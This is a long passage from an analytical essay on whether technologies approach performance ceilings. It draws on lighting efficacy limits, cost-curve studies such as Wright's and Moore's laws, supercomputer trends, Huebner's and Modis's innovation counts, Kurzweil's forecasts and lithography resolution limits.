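P(λ) is the power the lamp emits at wavelength λ, and V(λ) is the eye's sensitivity, which is 1 at 555 nanometres and lower elsewhere. The formula multiplies 683 by the eye's average sensitivity to the light in the mixture. For sunlight limited to wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres, that average is about 37%, which gives 251 lumens per watt. *Light production metrics of radiation sources* (2013) gives about 250 for the same case, and 179 for light with equal power at every wavelength from 380 to 780 nanometres.

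A lamp can do better by leaving out deep red and deep blue, which the eye barely sees. Murphy finds that leaving out every wavelength at which the eye has less than 5% of its peak sensitivity raises the figure for sunlight to 348, but the light no longer counts as white and makes objects look the wrong colour. If colours must stay acceptable, the maximum is about 310 for light like the Sun's and 370 for the warmer light of a traditional bulb.

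Better designs took lighting far beyond the filament's ceiling, but each one left less room for further improvement. Replacing candles with filaments raised efficacy about eightyfold, and replacing filaments with today's best LEDs raised it another fourteenfold. If the limit is 370 lumens per watt, whatever replaces the LED can improve on today's 210 by a factor of at most 1.8.

Even a calculated limit may apply only to some designs. The figure of 683 lumens per watt applies to every lamp, but Murphy's range of 250 to 370 is only for smooth spectra, which contain every colour between two cut-off points. He cites Coltrin and colleagues, who found that a mixture of four pure colours could in theory reach 408 and still show colours well. In practice, colours start to look wrong if the strengths of the four lights typically vary by about 10% from the design, and makers cannot easily get light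 sources that pure.

### Where new purposes come from

If each purpose has a ceiling, open-ended progress depends on new purposes. Some uses for LEDs arose this way, since nobody needed to light a laptop screen before laptops existed. In the second part of "The Unlimited Horizon" (The Roots of Progress, 2025), Crawford argues that people's idea of "enough" depends on what they grew up with. A family in 1800 with food in the larder and firewood for the winter felt it was doing fine, though people today would call it extremely poor.

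He also argues that better tools lead people to want new things. In societies as different as African villages and modern Singapore, people spend about an hour a day travelling. When their speed doubles, they go twice as far instead of saving half an hour, which lets them reach four times the area. They then make trips that nobody in their position made before.

The economist Robert Gordon has argued that the great inventions of 1870 to 1970, such as electricity and the car, could happen only once. *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* (Crawford) replies that every invention happens only once. It adds that individual fields run out, but people open new ones, such as computing in the twentieth century and mRNA technology in the twenty-first. This is a fair answer to Gordon's wording, but it does not show that there will always be new fields to open.

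Most of the future achievements Crawford lists, such as curing cancer, growing better food and travelling faster, are old purposes that technology serves badly. Fewer are new purposes, such as bringing back extinct species or making other planets habitable. The list therefore also supports a different point from the one Crawford wants to make, because the old purposes suggest that present performance is far below the ceiling, as supporters of a distant ceiling believe.

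Crawford accepts some ceilings. James Watt's engines had gaps of about a tenth of an inch, and makers now sell ball bearings accurate to 80 nanometres, about 32,000 times finer. Crawford notes that precision must stop at single atoms. An atom is roughly 0.2 nanometres across, so precision could still improve by a factor of about 400. He also accepts that research would end if people ever reached the best technology that physics allows, although he thinks the economy could keep growing by accumulating machines.

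He even expects AI to complete mathematics by answering all its open questions. But mathematicians can always ask new questions, so the problems open in 2025 are a poor guide to how many will be open later. Art, sport and exploration, which Crawford expects to occupy people when machines do most of the work, are open-ended in the same way, and none of them has a best possible performance for designs to approach.

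### Is computing short of uses?

In *Post-Scarcity Leads to Technological Stagnation* (2026), Charles Rosenbauer, who founded the American Compute Corporation, doubts that new purposes will arrive fast enough. He argues that computing now lacks uses rather than power. A laptop that costs less than $1,000 may do trillions of calculations a second, yet he wrote his article in a text editor, and a thirty-year-old computer could do nearly everything that editor does just as well. Video games used to create demand for faster chips, but the main obstacle to realistic graphics is now the cost of paying artists.

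New uses also have to bring in enough money to cover the cost of new chips. Rosenbauer puts the price of the masks, the stencils used to print a chip's circuits, at $1 million for the 28-nanometre generation, $10 million for 7 nanometres and $40 million for 3 nanometres. A chip factory may have cost a few billion dollars ten years ago, and modern sites are heading into the hundreds of billions. If people can't find uses valuable enough to cover such costs, chip makers will stop improving their products well before they reach a physical limit.

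The best reply comes from Rosenbauer's own history of computing. Nvidia released the GeForce 256 in 1999 to improve the graphics in games. Within a few years scientists were using such chips for other work, including protein-folding simulations, which ran at least twenty times faster. Graphics chips later made modern machine learning possible. Researchers had explored its methods in the 1980s, but their computers were too slow. Better graphics chips were worth building in 1999 even if nobody foresaw chatbots, and people found the new purpose because they already had the computing power.

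Rosenbauer treats language models as an exception and describes them as the first consumer application in decades whose demand for hardware has "no visible ceiling". This exception is very large. Crawford cites an estimate that the total power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every ten months at the end of 2024. He calculates that the chips for 100 AI assistants per American would use about 12 terawatts, more than half of the world's current energy use. Rosenbauer could answer that companies are betting on future demand, and that people may not want to pay for 100 assistants.

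He also proposes judging whether a technology is useful by whether people adopt it widely even while it is still primitive. He concludes from the limited use of virtual reality that nobody has yet found a good purpose for it. An observer applying the same test in 1990 would have dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's language models.

Rosenbauer's point about cost is stronger, because a new purpose supports better chips only if people will pay enough for it. A sharp fall in spending on AI would test the two views. If he is right, much of the hardware would sit unused and chips would stop improving for lack of buyers. If new purposes follow cheap computing, other users would adopt the hardware within a few years, as machine-learning researchers did with graphics chips.

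### How broadly to define a purpose

The wording of a purpose can decide whether it has a ceiling. "Making light with a hot filament" describes a design, so it certainly has a ceiling. "Making white light from electricity" has a ceiling of a few hundred lumens per watt. "Letting someone read at night" has no obvious ceiling, because the reader can use less light, or none with an audiobook. Lighting a room of 20 square metres at 300 lumens per square metre takes 6,000 lumens, or 29 watts with the best bulbs. Lighting only the open book takes about 18 lumens, or less than a tenth of a watt, which saves more than 99% of the electricity without a better bulb.

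Arthur accepts that purposes can be "hazy, multiple, and changing", and gives the computer as an example. A new principle often changes the purpose. Line printers in the 1970s could print only a fixed set of characters, while laser printers could print any image. The laser printer was both a better design for printing text and an early design for printing pictures. Because a purpose can be described narrowly or broadly after the fact, people who believe in ceilings and their opponents can each choose the description that supports their view.

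If people may choose the purpose afterwards, no evidence can settle the dispute. A narrow enough purpose is almost guaranteed to have a ceiling, and a broad enough one may never show any. To make the hypothesis testable, someone has to fix the purpose, the constraints and the ceiling before seeing the results. One procedure would be:

1. Describe what the user gets, without naming a device, a material or a principle. "White light for a home" is acceptable, but "light from a filament" is not.
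2. Choose one measure of performance, and set minimum standards for everything else that matters to users, such as price, colour and safety. Count every design that meets them, including designs nobody has invented yet.
3. List the constraints, and decide which changes, such as a new law or a doubling of energy prices, would end the test.
4. Calculate the ceiling from something other than past performance, and state the level at which progress should have slowed.
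5. Pick the purposes by a rule, for example at random from a list of what households and firms bought in a given year, so that nobody can select only the cases that suit them.

For the second step, Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, suggest measures such as how fast a machine cuts or how many bits a computer processes each second. The fourth step needs a definite curve, such as a logistic curve. On that curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the performance already reached, so it has halved by the time performance is halfway to the ceiling.

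Someone could have set up such a test for home lighting in 2013, using warm white light of acceptable colour and Murphy's limit of 370 lumens per watt. The small LED lamp of that year was at 15% of the limit. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate would be 85% of its original value at that point and 43% at 210 lumens per watt. If bulbs that met the standards had kept improving by the same percentage up to 210, that would be evidence against a logistic slowdown but not against the ceiling. A bulb that met the standards and gave 400 lumens per watt would show that the ceiling was wrong. Distinguishing a real slowdown from chance variation is a separate statistical problem.

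Although nobody can list new purposes in advance, researchers could measure how much people spend on them once they appear. They could list the purposes people spent money on in 2026, then measure what share of spending in 2046 went to purposes not on the list. If they repeated this every twenty years and the share kept falling, the supply of new purposes would seem to be running low. If the share held steady while performance on the old purposes levelled off, that would support Crawford's view. The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as new, because one person may see a video call as serving a new purpose and another may see it as a better telephone.

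## Do measured technologies level off?

Researchers have studied decades of records on dozens of technologies. Most of the records show improvement at a fairly steady percentage rate, with little sign of a ceiling. This is weaker evidence against a ceiling than it seems, because the largest collections measure cost rather than performance and include few technologies that failed to improve.

### Costs that fall by a steady percentage

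Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost records for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. Each record covers between 10 and 39 years. The researchers put themselves in the position of a forecaster in each past year, fitted several formulas to the data available by then, and checked the forecasts against later costs. Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, gave the best forecasts, and a general form of Moore's law came close:

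Moore's law: cost = B e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the number of units made so far, and B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. Under Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles.

Moore's law and Wright's law forecast almost equally well because the production of most technologies also grew exponentially. If x = e^(gt), Wright's formula becomes B e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount.

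The laws give different forecasts if production stops growing. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts cost by a fifth, and total production doubles every three years, so cost falls by about 7% a year. If yearly output then levels off because everyone who wants the product already buys it, the next doubling takes 4.3 years, the one after that 8.7 and the third 17.3. Over those 30 years cost falls by 49%, whereas with growing production it would have fallen by about 90%. The curve flattens even though the formula contains no lower limit on cost. Nagy and colleagues had hardly any cases of shrinking production, so their data cannot show how often this happens.

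Wright's law also provides little evidence about ceilings on designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better ways of manufacturing a fixed design, not new designs. An aircraft can therefore become cheaper to build for years while its performance stays the same.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested Moore's law on 53 technologies, mostly from one database. Costs fell by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors, 10% for solar modules and 2% for milk and electric cookers. Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data.

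Their forecasts improved when they used longer stretches of past data. If progress had usually slowed within these records, including the older years would have made the forecasts worse. But when they forecast more than about 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted. An approaching ceiling would have that effect, though few of the records are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

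### A century of performance

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) measured performance instead of cost alone, and followed functions such as storing energy rather than single products. Most of their measures divide something users want by something users have to give up, as in watt-hours per kilogram of battery. They combined eight measures for energy with six from an earlier study of information technology. Most of the records cover more than a century and end around 2005.

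| Function | Measure | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Calculations a second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 31% |
| Storing information | Amount stored per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26% |
| Sending information | Bandwidth | 1850–2004 | 19% |
| Sending power | Watts times kilometres | 1889–2005 | 13% |
| Sending power | Watts times kilometres per dollar | 1889–2005 | 4% |
| Engines and motors | Watts per kilogram | 1881–2002 | 5% |
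| Storing energy | Watt-hours per kilogram | 1884–2005 | 3% |

Individual designs did level off. Alternating-current power lines showed signs of saturation, but high-voltage direct-current lines took over, and the total kept rising without a visible break. Koh and Magee found a clear sign of saturation in only one of the 14 measures, the power that an engine or motor delivers per dollar, which had hardly improved for 60 years. They suggest that demands for lower fuel use, less noise and cleaner exhaust had raised the cost. This fits the bounded view's prediction that makers shift their effort to other goals when the main measure stalls.

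Koh and Magee go too far when they call S-curves "totally inconsistent" with their results. They compared exponential growth with a straight line but did not fit an S-curve. Exponential growth and an S-curve look alike until performance gets fairly close to the ceiling, so ruling out a straight line does not rule out an S-curve. The growth rate also depends heavily on the choice of measure. Power companies can raise watts times kilometres simply by building bigger lines, which helps explain why that figure grew three times as fast as the same figure per dollar.

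Some long records of computing show growth speeding up. Farmer and Lafond cite two studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of up to about 50 years. This supports Kurzweil's account of computing in the twentieth century, but not his extension of it to technology in general.

### Long pauses between improvements

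The performance of a single design does not always follow a smooth curve. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and rejected the single S-curve as a general pattern. They found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this pattern into a model that predicts how long it will be until a technology next improves, and by how much. They tested the model on 25 technologies for lighting, computer memory, displays, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they measured the best product on sale by the feature customers cared about most, such as a printer's resolution.

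They compared forecasts for the last five years of each record. On a logarithmic scale, the median error was 5% for the step-and-wait model, 8% for the logistic curve and 12% for exponential growth. Assuming no change gave an error of 6%, lower than either smooth curve. When the researchers added information such as the number of rival technologies, all three models tied at 7%, but step-and-wait was still clearly better on their other measure of error.

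A few years without improvement are normal and are weak evidence of a ceiling. The average wait between improvements was 20 years for incandescent lamps, 14 for gas-discharge lamps, 3.6 for LEDs and 1.9 for optical fibre. If improvements came at random with these average waits, the chance of seeing none in five years would be 78% for incandescent lamps, 25% for LEDs and 7% for optical fibre. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) reports that gas-discharge lighting stagnated for almost 20 years and then regained the lead. If improvements came at random with an average wait of 14 years, about one wait in four would be that long.

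Sood and colleagues also report that technologies introduced later tend to improve faster. This may not reflect a general acceleration, because their sample mixes older lamp technologies with newer communication technologies. The pattern is much less clear within single markets. Magnetic storage, the oldest of the five memory technologies, improved fastest, and newer displays did not consistently improve faster than older ones.

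The study leaves out cost and research spending, and five years is too short to test most ceilings. Its method also makes progress look more abrupt than it is, because it does not count laboratory improvements until someone sells them.

### Technologies missing from the records

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, about a fifth, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. The dropped technologies included crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. Excluding them made sense for a study of how to forecast improving technologies, but it means the results cannot show how common steady improvement is.

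The original 66 were not a random sample either. The researchers used whatever records they could find, and people are more likely to keep records of a technology that is changing quickly. A product that fails soon after launch leaves too short a record. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production.

Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept from the collection, counting metals as chemicals, as they do. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those records end by then. They cover years when the production of plastics and synthetic fibres was growing rapidly, and cannot show whether costs levelled off afterwards.

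Raw material prices have followed a very different pattern from the technologies in the main sample. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. In related work on more than a hundred minerals, no price changed by as much as a factor of ten in a century. These prices did not fall quickly and then level off, as they would for a technology that improved quickly and then approached a ceiling. Better mining equipment has probably made up for having to dig deeper or use poorer deposits, so a flat price can hide a good deal of technical progress.

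### Falling cost and rising performance

Cost can understate progress when a product improves. A television today does far more than one from 1960, but the price per set does not reflect this. Cost can also fall while performance hardly changes, as with air travel across oceans.

Solar power shows how far the two measures can diverge. Farmer and Lafond expected the price of solar modules, $0.82 per watt in 2013, to keep falling by about 10% a year. Their formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, in 2013 money, with a 5% chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013. By 2024 the world market price had already fallen by nearly nine tenths, to about 10 cents, partly because a glut had forced manufacturers to sell at a loss.

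Over the same period, the share of sunlight that a typical panel turns into electricity rose only from about 16% to 22%. An ordinary silicon cell cannot exceed about 29%. Willems places solar panels on the flat part of their S-curve, which is largely right for the efficiency of this design but wrong for its cost. The 29% limit applies only to this design, because researchers can stack several materials to catch more of the sunlight.

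Batteries also show why the measure matters. The energy that the best batteries store per kilogram grew by only about 3% a year in Koh and Magee's data. Lead–acid batteries still stored more energy per dollar than lithium-ion batteries in 2005, and Koh and Magee saw no consistent trend towards lithium-ion overtaking them. Since 2010, however, the price of lithium-ion packs has fallen by about 90%, and they now compete with lead–acid batteries on cost in many uses. Carmakers and electronics companies were willing to pay extra for light batteries, so manufacturers had reason to make far more of them. Wright's law describes this kind of progress better than a curve that depends only on the date.

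### More research for the same growth

Progress can stay steady even as it gets harder, if people put more work into it every year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, with the growth it produced. Thorstad's figure for Moore's law, an eighteenfold rise in effort between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year, comes from their work. They found a similar pattern in farming, where research on improving major American crops grew much faster than the crops' yields.

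Jones's equation shows what the extra effort achieved. The figures for Moore's law make λ about five times β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If researchers did not duplicate one another's work, λ is 1 and β is about 0.19. With a constant number of researchers, the number of transistors would then have grown by 41% in the first year but by only about 9% a year at the end. By 2014 it would have risen about 1,100-fold instead of three-million-fold. Chip makers' research also had other goals, such as lower power use, so the figures may exaggerate how hard it was to fit more transistors on a chip.

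Both sides can accept this result. People who expect a slowdown can point out that the number of human researchers can't grow by 7% a year forever, so progress will slow when that growth stops. Supporters of the Singularity thesis can answer that growing research effort produced rapid progress for four decades, and that machines could supply much more effort than people can.

Rising effort is not in itself evidence of a ceiling, because in Jones's equation A can grow without limit even with a constant number of researchers, though ever more slowly. A nearby ceiling would make the required effort rise ever more steeply. If the growth rate also shrank in proportion to the distance left to the ceiling, as on a logistic curve, then with λ = 1 keeping growth steady would take twice as much effort halfway to the ceiling as it would without one, ten times as much at 90% of it and a hundred times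 as much at 99%. We can't tell from a total for 43 years whether this was happening. We might be able to tell from the yearly figures, if the required effort grew faster as chips neared a limit that engineers had calculated beforehand.

### Supercomputers since 2013

The TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, shows a clear slowdown. Vinding reports that the speed of the slowest machine on the list grew exponentially from the early 1990s until 2010, then fell below that trend. The speed of the fastest machine and the combined speed of all 500 fell below their trends after about 2013. When Vinding wrote, all 500 machines together were slower than the single fastest would have been if its old trend had continued.

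The fastest machine on the lists performed about 60 billion calculations a second in June 1993, 34 quadrillion in June 2013 and 1.74 quintillion in November 2024. The top speed grew by 94% a year from 1993 to 2013 and by 41% a year from 2013 to 2024. If the earlier rate had continued, the fastest machine in late 2024 would have been nearly 40 times faster than it was.

Speed that grows 41% a year still doubles every two years, so growth has slowed but is still exponential. Before 2013, supercomputers improved faster than their chips did, partly because their owners kept buying machines with more processors. Processor counts could not keep rising at that pace without enormous budgets and power supplies, so the slowdown may reflect limits on spending as much as limits on chips. Corbet also cites the list as a sign that technology is slowing down, but showing a lasting ceiling on computing would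 require evidence that more money and better designs no longer increased speed.

The TOP500 also covers only machines whose owners submit results on a particular test, and it omits many of the largest computers for training AI. Vinding wrote that the computing used in the largest AI training runs did not seem to have grown after 2018, but it has since grown many times over. Some of the money that might once have bought a record-breaking scientific computer now goes to machines that are not on the list.

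### Where progress slows near a limit

None of these studies compared each technology's growth rate with its distance from a calculated limit, which would be the most direct test of the bounded view. The evidence for a slowdown therefore comes from particular kinds of technology.

The prediction works best for machines that burn fuel. Koh and Magee estimate that the efficiency of turning fuel into motion rose by 1.3% a year. Steam turbines had reached about 40% by 2000. At that rate, they would pass the Carnot limit of about 66% for steam at 600°C in about 2039. Hotter steam would raise that limit, but no engine can exceed 100%, which the trend would reach by about 2071. Improvement at 1.3% a year therefore has to end within decades, whatever new designs engineers find.

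Coal-fired electricity also fits the prediction that improving one part of a technology improves the whole by less. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of this electricity, and that cost would remain even if the power station were free. Typical stations turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, and Farmer and Lafond note that raising this to two thirds would be only a twofold improvement. Solar modules improved twofold every seven and a half years on average.

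In information technology, only individual designs fit the prediction. A method of storing or sending data often stops improving, but users have usually been able to switch to another, and storage and transmission overall kept improving for more than a century. Koh and Magee attribute part of the difference to physics. Every conversion of energy wastes some of it, whereas a message can in principle arrive with no loss of information. Engineers can also improve the parts of a computer more independently than the parts of an engine. The physical limits on computing are so far above present machines that a century of steady growth does not rule out a ceiling.

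## Can a ceiling be forecast before it is reached?

A technology can be improving steadily while heading for a ceiling, so forecasters have tried to predict ceilings. Some fit a curve to past progress, which has worked poorly. Others calculate a limit from physics, which has worked better, but some of these limits depended on a particular lens or material, or on what users wanted at the time.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

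A logistic curve that starts at 1 has the formula

performance = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t is time. The table compares two technologies with the same r but different ceilings.

| rt | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 17 | 20 |
| 4 | 36 | 52 |
| 5 | 60 | 129 |
| 6 | 80 | 288 |

If r is 10% a year, rt reaches 2 after 20 years. The two technologies then differ by 6%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. The difference is obvious after 40 years, when rt is 4, but by then the technology with the lower ceiling has passed a third of that ceiling.

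A forecaster can also look for a slowdown. On a logistic curve, the growth rate g at performance P is r(1 − P/K), so

K = P/(1 − g/r)

Suppose a technology is at a tenth of its ceiling, where its growth rate g is 90% of the initial rate r. A forecaster who measures 85% will put the ceiling at 6.7 times present performance, when the correct figure is 10. One who measures 95% will put it at 20 times, and one who measures 100% will find no ceiling. Halfway to the ceiling, an error of five percentage points matters much less, as the estimates run from 1.8 to 2.2 times present performance when the correct figure is 2.

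The curve may also not be logistic. In the formula that Epoch AI's GATE model uses for chips, growth has fallen to 40% of its original rate by the time hardware reaches 1% of its ceiling. A forecaster who assumed this curve was logistic would conclude that hardware could improve by only another two thirds, when it could still improve a hundredfold.

Fitting a curve to past data can give the wrong ceiling even when the highest possible value is known. The share of people who use the internet, for example, cannot exceed 100%. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that the physicist Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72%. About 92% of Americans now use the internet. Modis had presented the figure as a rough illustration and recognised that new data could change the curve.

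### Counting innovations

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner applied curve fitting to technology as a whole. He looked for an economic limit, which he expected people to reach before any physical one. For example, engineers could dig a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, but it would not be worth the cost.

Jonathan Huebner took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The curve he fitted to this rate of innovation per head peaks in 1873. He assumed that the rate would keep falling along a bell-shaped curve and added up all the past and future innovations that the curve implied. By this count, technology had reached 85% of its limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. The rate per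 head would fall below its highest Dark Ages level in 2024.

The peak comes early because Huebner divides innovations by population. Multiplying his formula by population gives yearly world totals of roughly 22 innovations for 1873, 41 for 1980 and 23 for 2024. On his own curve, the total therefore kept rising for about a century after the 1873 peak, and the "Dark Ages" year of 2024 has about as many innovations as 1873. Huebner told the science writer Robert Adler that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages (Adler, 2005, *Entering a dark age of innovation*).

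A falling rate per head is also weak evidence of a nearby limit. Huebner assumed that the rate would follow a bell curve if technology had a limit and rise exponentially if it did not. But the rate can also fall while technology keeps advancing, if ideas keep getting harder to find but never run out. Huebner also suggested that people might instead be reaching the limits of the human brain, in which case artificial intelligence could raise the rate again.

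Kurzweil told Adler that the list of events was arbitrary. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas of nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computing. John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, accepted Huebner's findings but argued that progress increasingly happens inside machines, where people don't notice it. Bailey (2005) explains in *Creative Accounting* that a list that counts the car as one innovation misses the differences between a Model T and a Toyota Prius.

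Huebner replied that a change is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology do not notice it. But his list includes 37 separate events from space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. He correctly pointed out that removing such entries would make the recent decline steeper. Their inclusion still shows that the editors did not apply one standard of importance, and the forecast depends on a consistent standard over five centuries.

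The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that a researcher named Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Huebner's numbers therefore don't just reflect one publisher's choices, although different historians can overlook the same things. Using citations instead of historians' judgement has not settled the matter either. INSEAD, a business school, describes a continuing dispute over the finding that papers and patents have become less disruptive.

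Huebner's second measure was American patents per head, which peaked in 1916 and then fell by half. He thought the data looked more like a bell curve than exponential growth, despite an upswing in the 1990s, but the upswing has since continued past the 1916 peak. Computerworld gives 410 patents per million people for 1916 and about 387 for 2011. *U.S. Granted Patents*, from the American economic statistics database FRED, lists 167,115 patents for inventions by US residents in 2019, or about 509 per million, nearly a quarter above the 1916 figure.

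Rothwell, Lobo and colleagues (2013), in *Patenting Prosperity*, calculate that American research produced one patent for every $1.8 million spent from 1953 to 1974 and one for every $3.5 million after that, adjusted for inflation. A rise in the number of patents therefore does not prove that inventing has become easier. Some of the extra cost may have paid for better patents. The figures support Huebner's claim that new technology takes more effort, but not his estimate of how much technology is left to find.

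### Who decides what counts as a milestone?

Modis also expects change to slow, though more gradually than Huebner does. He told Adler that about as much change lies ahead as behind. His evidence is a list of 28 milestones, which he compiled from 13 sources about twenty years ago. It begins with the Big Bang and ends in about 1995 with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, gives equal importance to every milestone in a list that Kurzweil used as evidence of acceleration. He assumes that each milestone adds an amount of complexity inversely proportional to the time before the next one, so complexity rises quickly when milestones come close together. An exponential curve and a logistic curve fit the data about equally well, except at the latest point, which the exponential curve puts too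 high, but the two curves give very different forecasts.

| Next milestones | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis reports that none of the five milestones forecast from the exponential curve has appeared, and concludes that change is now at its peak. Kurzweil has answered that he and Modis disagree only about how long S-curves take to level off.

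The milestones on the exponential curve get closer together so quickly that infinitely many would have to occur by about 2022. Their absence is evidence against extrapolating this list, but not against Kurzweil's own forecast, which puts the Singularity in 2045.

Modis's evidence for a slowdown rests largely on one gap between milestones. The recent gaps were 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. Each of the first three was about 40% as long as the one before it, so the fourth should have been about 20 years. Counting the first microprocessor, sold in 1971, as a milestone would have split the 45-year gap into one of 21 years, which fits the pattern, and one of 24 years, which is too long. Modis also counts the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy and Sputnik as a single milestone. Counting them separately would leave gaps of only a few years.

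Artificial intelligence since 2022 is an obvious candidate for the 29th milestone. Modis's paper grew out of a talk he gave in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He suggests that achievements in AI, robotics and other fields could together form the milestone due in 2033. But if the internet qualifies, machines that hold conversations and write software probably do too. A milestone in 2022 would come 27 years after the last one. The exponential curve implies a gap of 14 years and the logistic curve one of 38, so neither forecast would be right. The gap would also be much shorter than the previous gap of 45 years, which would count against the claim that change has already peaked.

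Modis can still place AI in a cluster centred on 2033, and his opponents can divide it into several milestones. A fair test would need judges who did not know either curve, and rules written in advance for what counts as a milestone and how to date it.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's forecasts for computing are easier to check because they give a price, a speed and a date. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for one human brain, by about 2023. GATE's starting value for 2025 is 10¹⁸ calculations a year per dollar of hardware, or about 3 × 10¹³ a second for $1,000. His figure was about 600 times too high, even allowing for the two extra years. Counting less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster, would narrow the gap but not close it.

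According to Bailey, Kurzweil also predicted that by 2050 $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all the human brains on Earth. At his estimate for one brain, ten billion brains would perform 2 × 10²⁶ calculations a second. Computing per dollar would have to double every seven months from 2025 to meet that prediction, whereas GATE starts with a doubling about every two and a half years.

Kurzweil underestimated how long chips would keep improving. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but in that year chip makers began large-scale production with a new way of printing circuits, which, according to Yen's *EUV lithography*, allowed Moore's law to continue. Kurzweil's argument depends on an old design reaching its limit and a better one replacing it. The old design lasted longer than he expected, yet computing became cheaper more slowly than he had forecast.

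These misses do not settle whether Kurzweil's forecasts about machine intelligence are right. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on computing, so AI could advance quickly even though $1,000 bought much less computing than he expected. In 2002 he publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The bet has written rules, which makes it a better test of his forecasts than a list of milestones.

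An earlier forecast of runaway progress has failed. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technical progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, extrapolating from the growth of coal production.

### The limit that chip makers kept passing

Chip makers print circuits by lithography. They shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. The finest detail they can print is

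resolution = k₁ × wavelength/numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ depends on the optics and the resist. A smaller resolution is better.

*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) traces forecasts of the limit from 1977 onwards. Experts at first took k₁ to be 1 and the largest useful aperture to be 0.167, and thought it would be hard to use wavelengths below 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). With these values, the formula gives a limit of 1.44 microns. Many expected X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to replace light.

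The aperture of 0.167 looked like a fact about lenses, but it came from what chip makers wanted. A wafer is never perfectly flat or perfectly placed, so the image has to stay sharp over some distance above and below it. This distance is the depth of focus:

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength/aperture²

In optical lithography, the smallest feature a lens can print is k₁λ/NA and its depth of focus is k₂λ/NA², where λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture. Chip makers wanted the depth of focus to be three times the smallest feature size. The wavelength then cancels out, and the largest aperture is k₂/(3k₁), or 0.167 with k₁ at 1 and k₂ at 0.5. Once chip makers could position and process wafers more precisely, they needed less depth of focus and could use lenses with larger apertures. Lens makers learned to produce those lenses, and better resists reduced k₁.

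By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years, but they were wrong again. The best later machines of this type use a wavelength of 0.193 microns, put water between the lens and the wafer to reach an aperture of 1.35, and bring k₁ close to 0.25, the lowest value physically possible for closely spaced lines in a single exposure. With these values the formula gives about 0.036 microns, 40 times finer than the original limit. The shorter wavelength, which experts had expected to bring nearly all further progress, contributed a factor of only 1.2, while the larger aperture contributed 8 and the lower k₁ contributed 4.

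Even the 0.036-micron limit applies only to a single exposure. Electronics360 reports that chip makers use repeated exposures to print patterns well below the optical limit of these machines.

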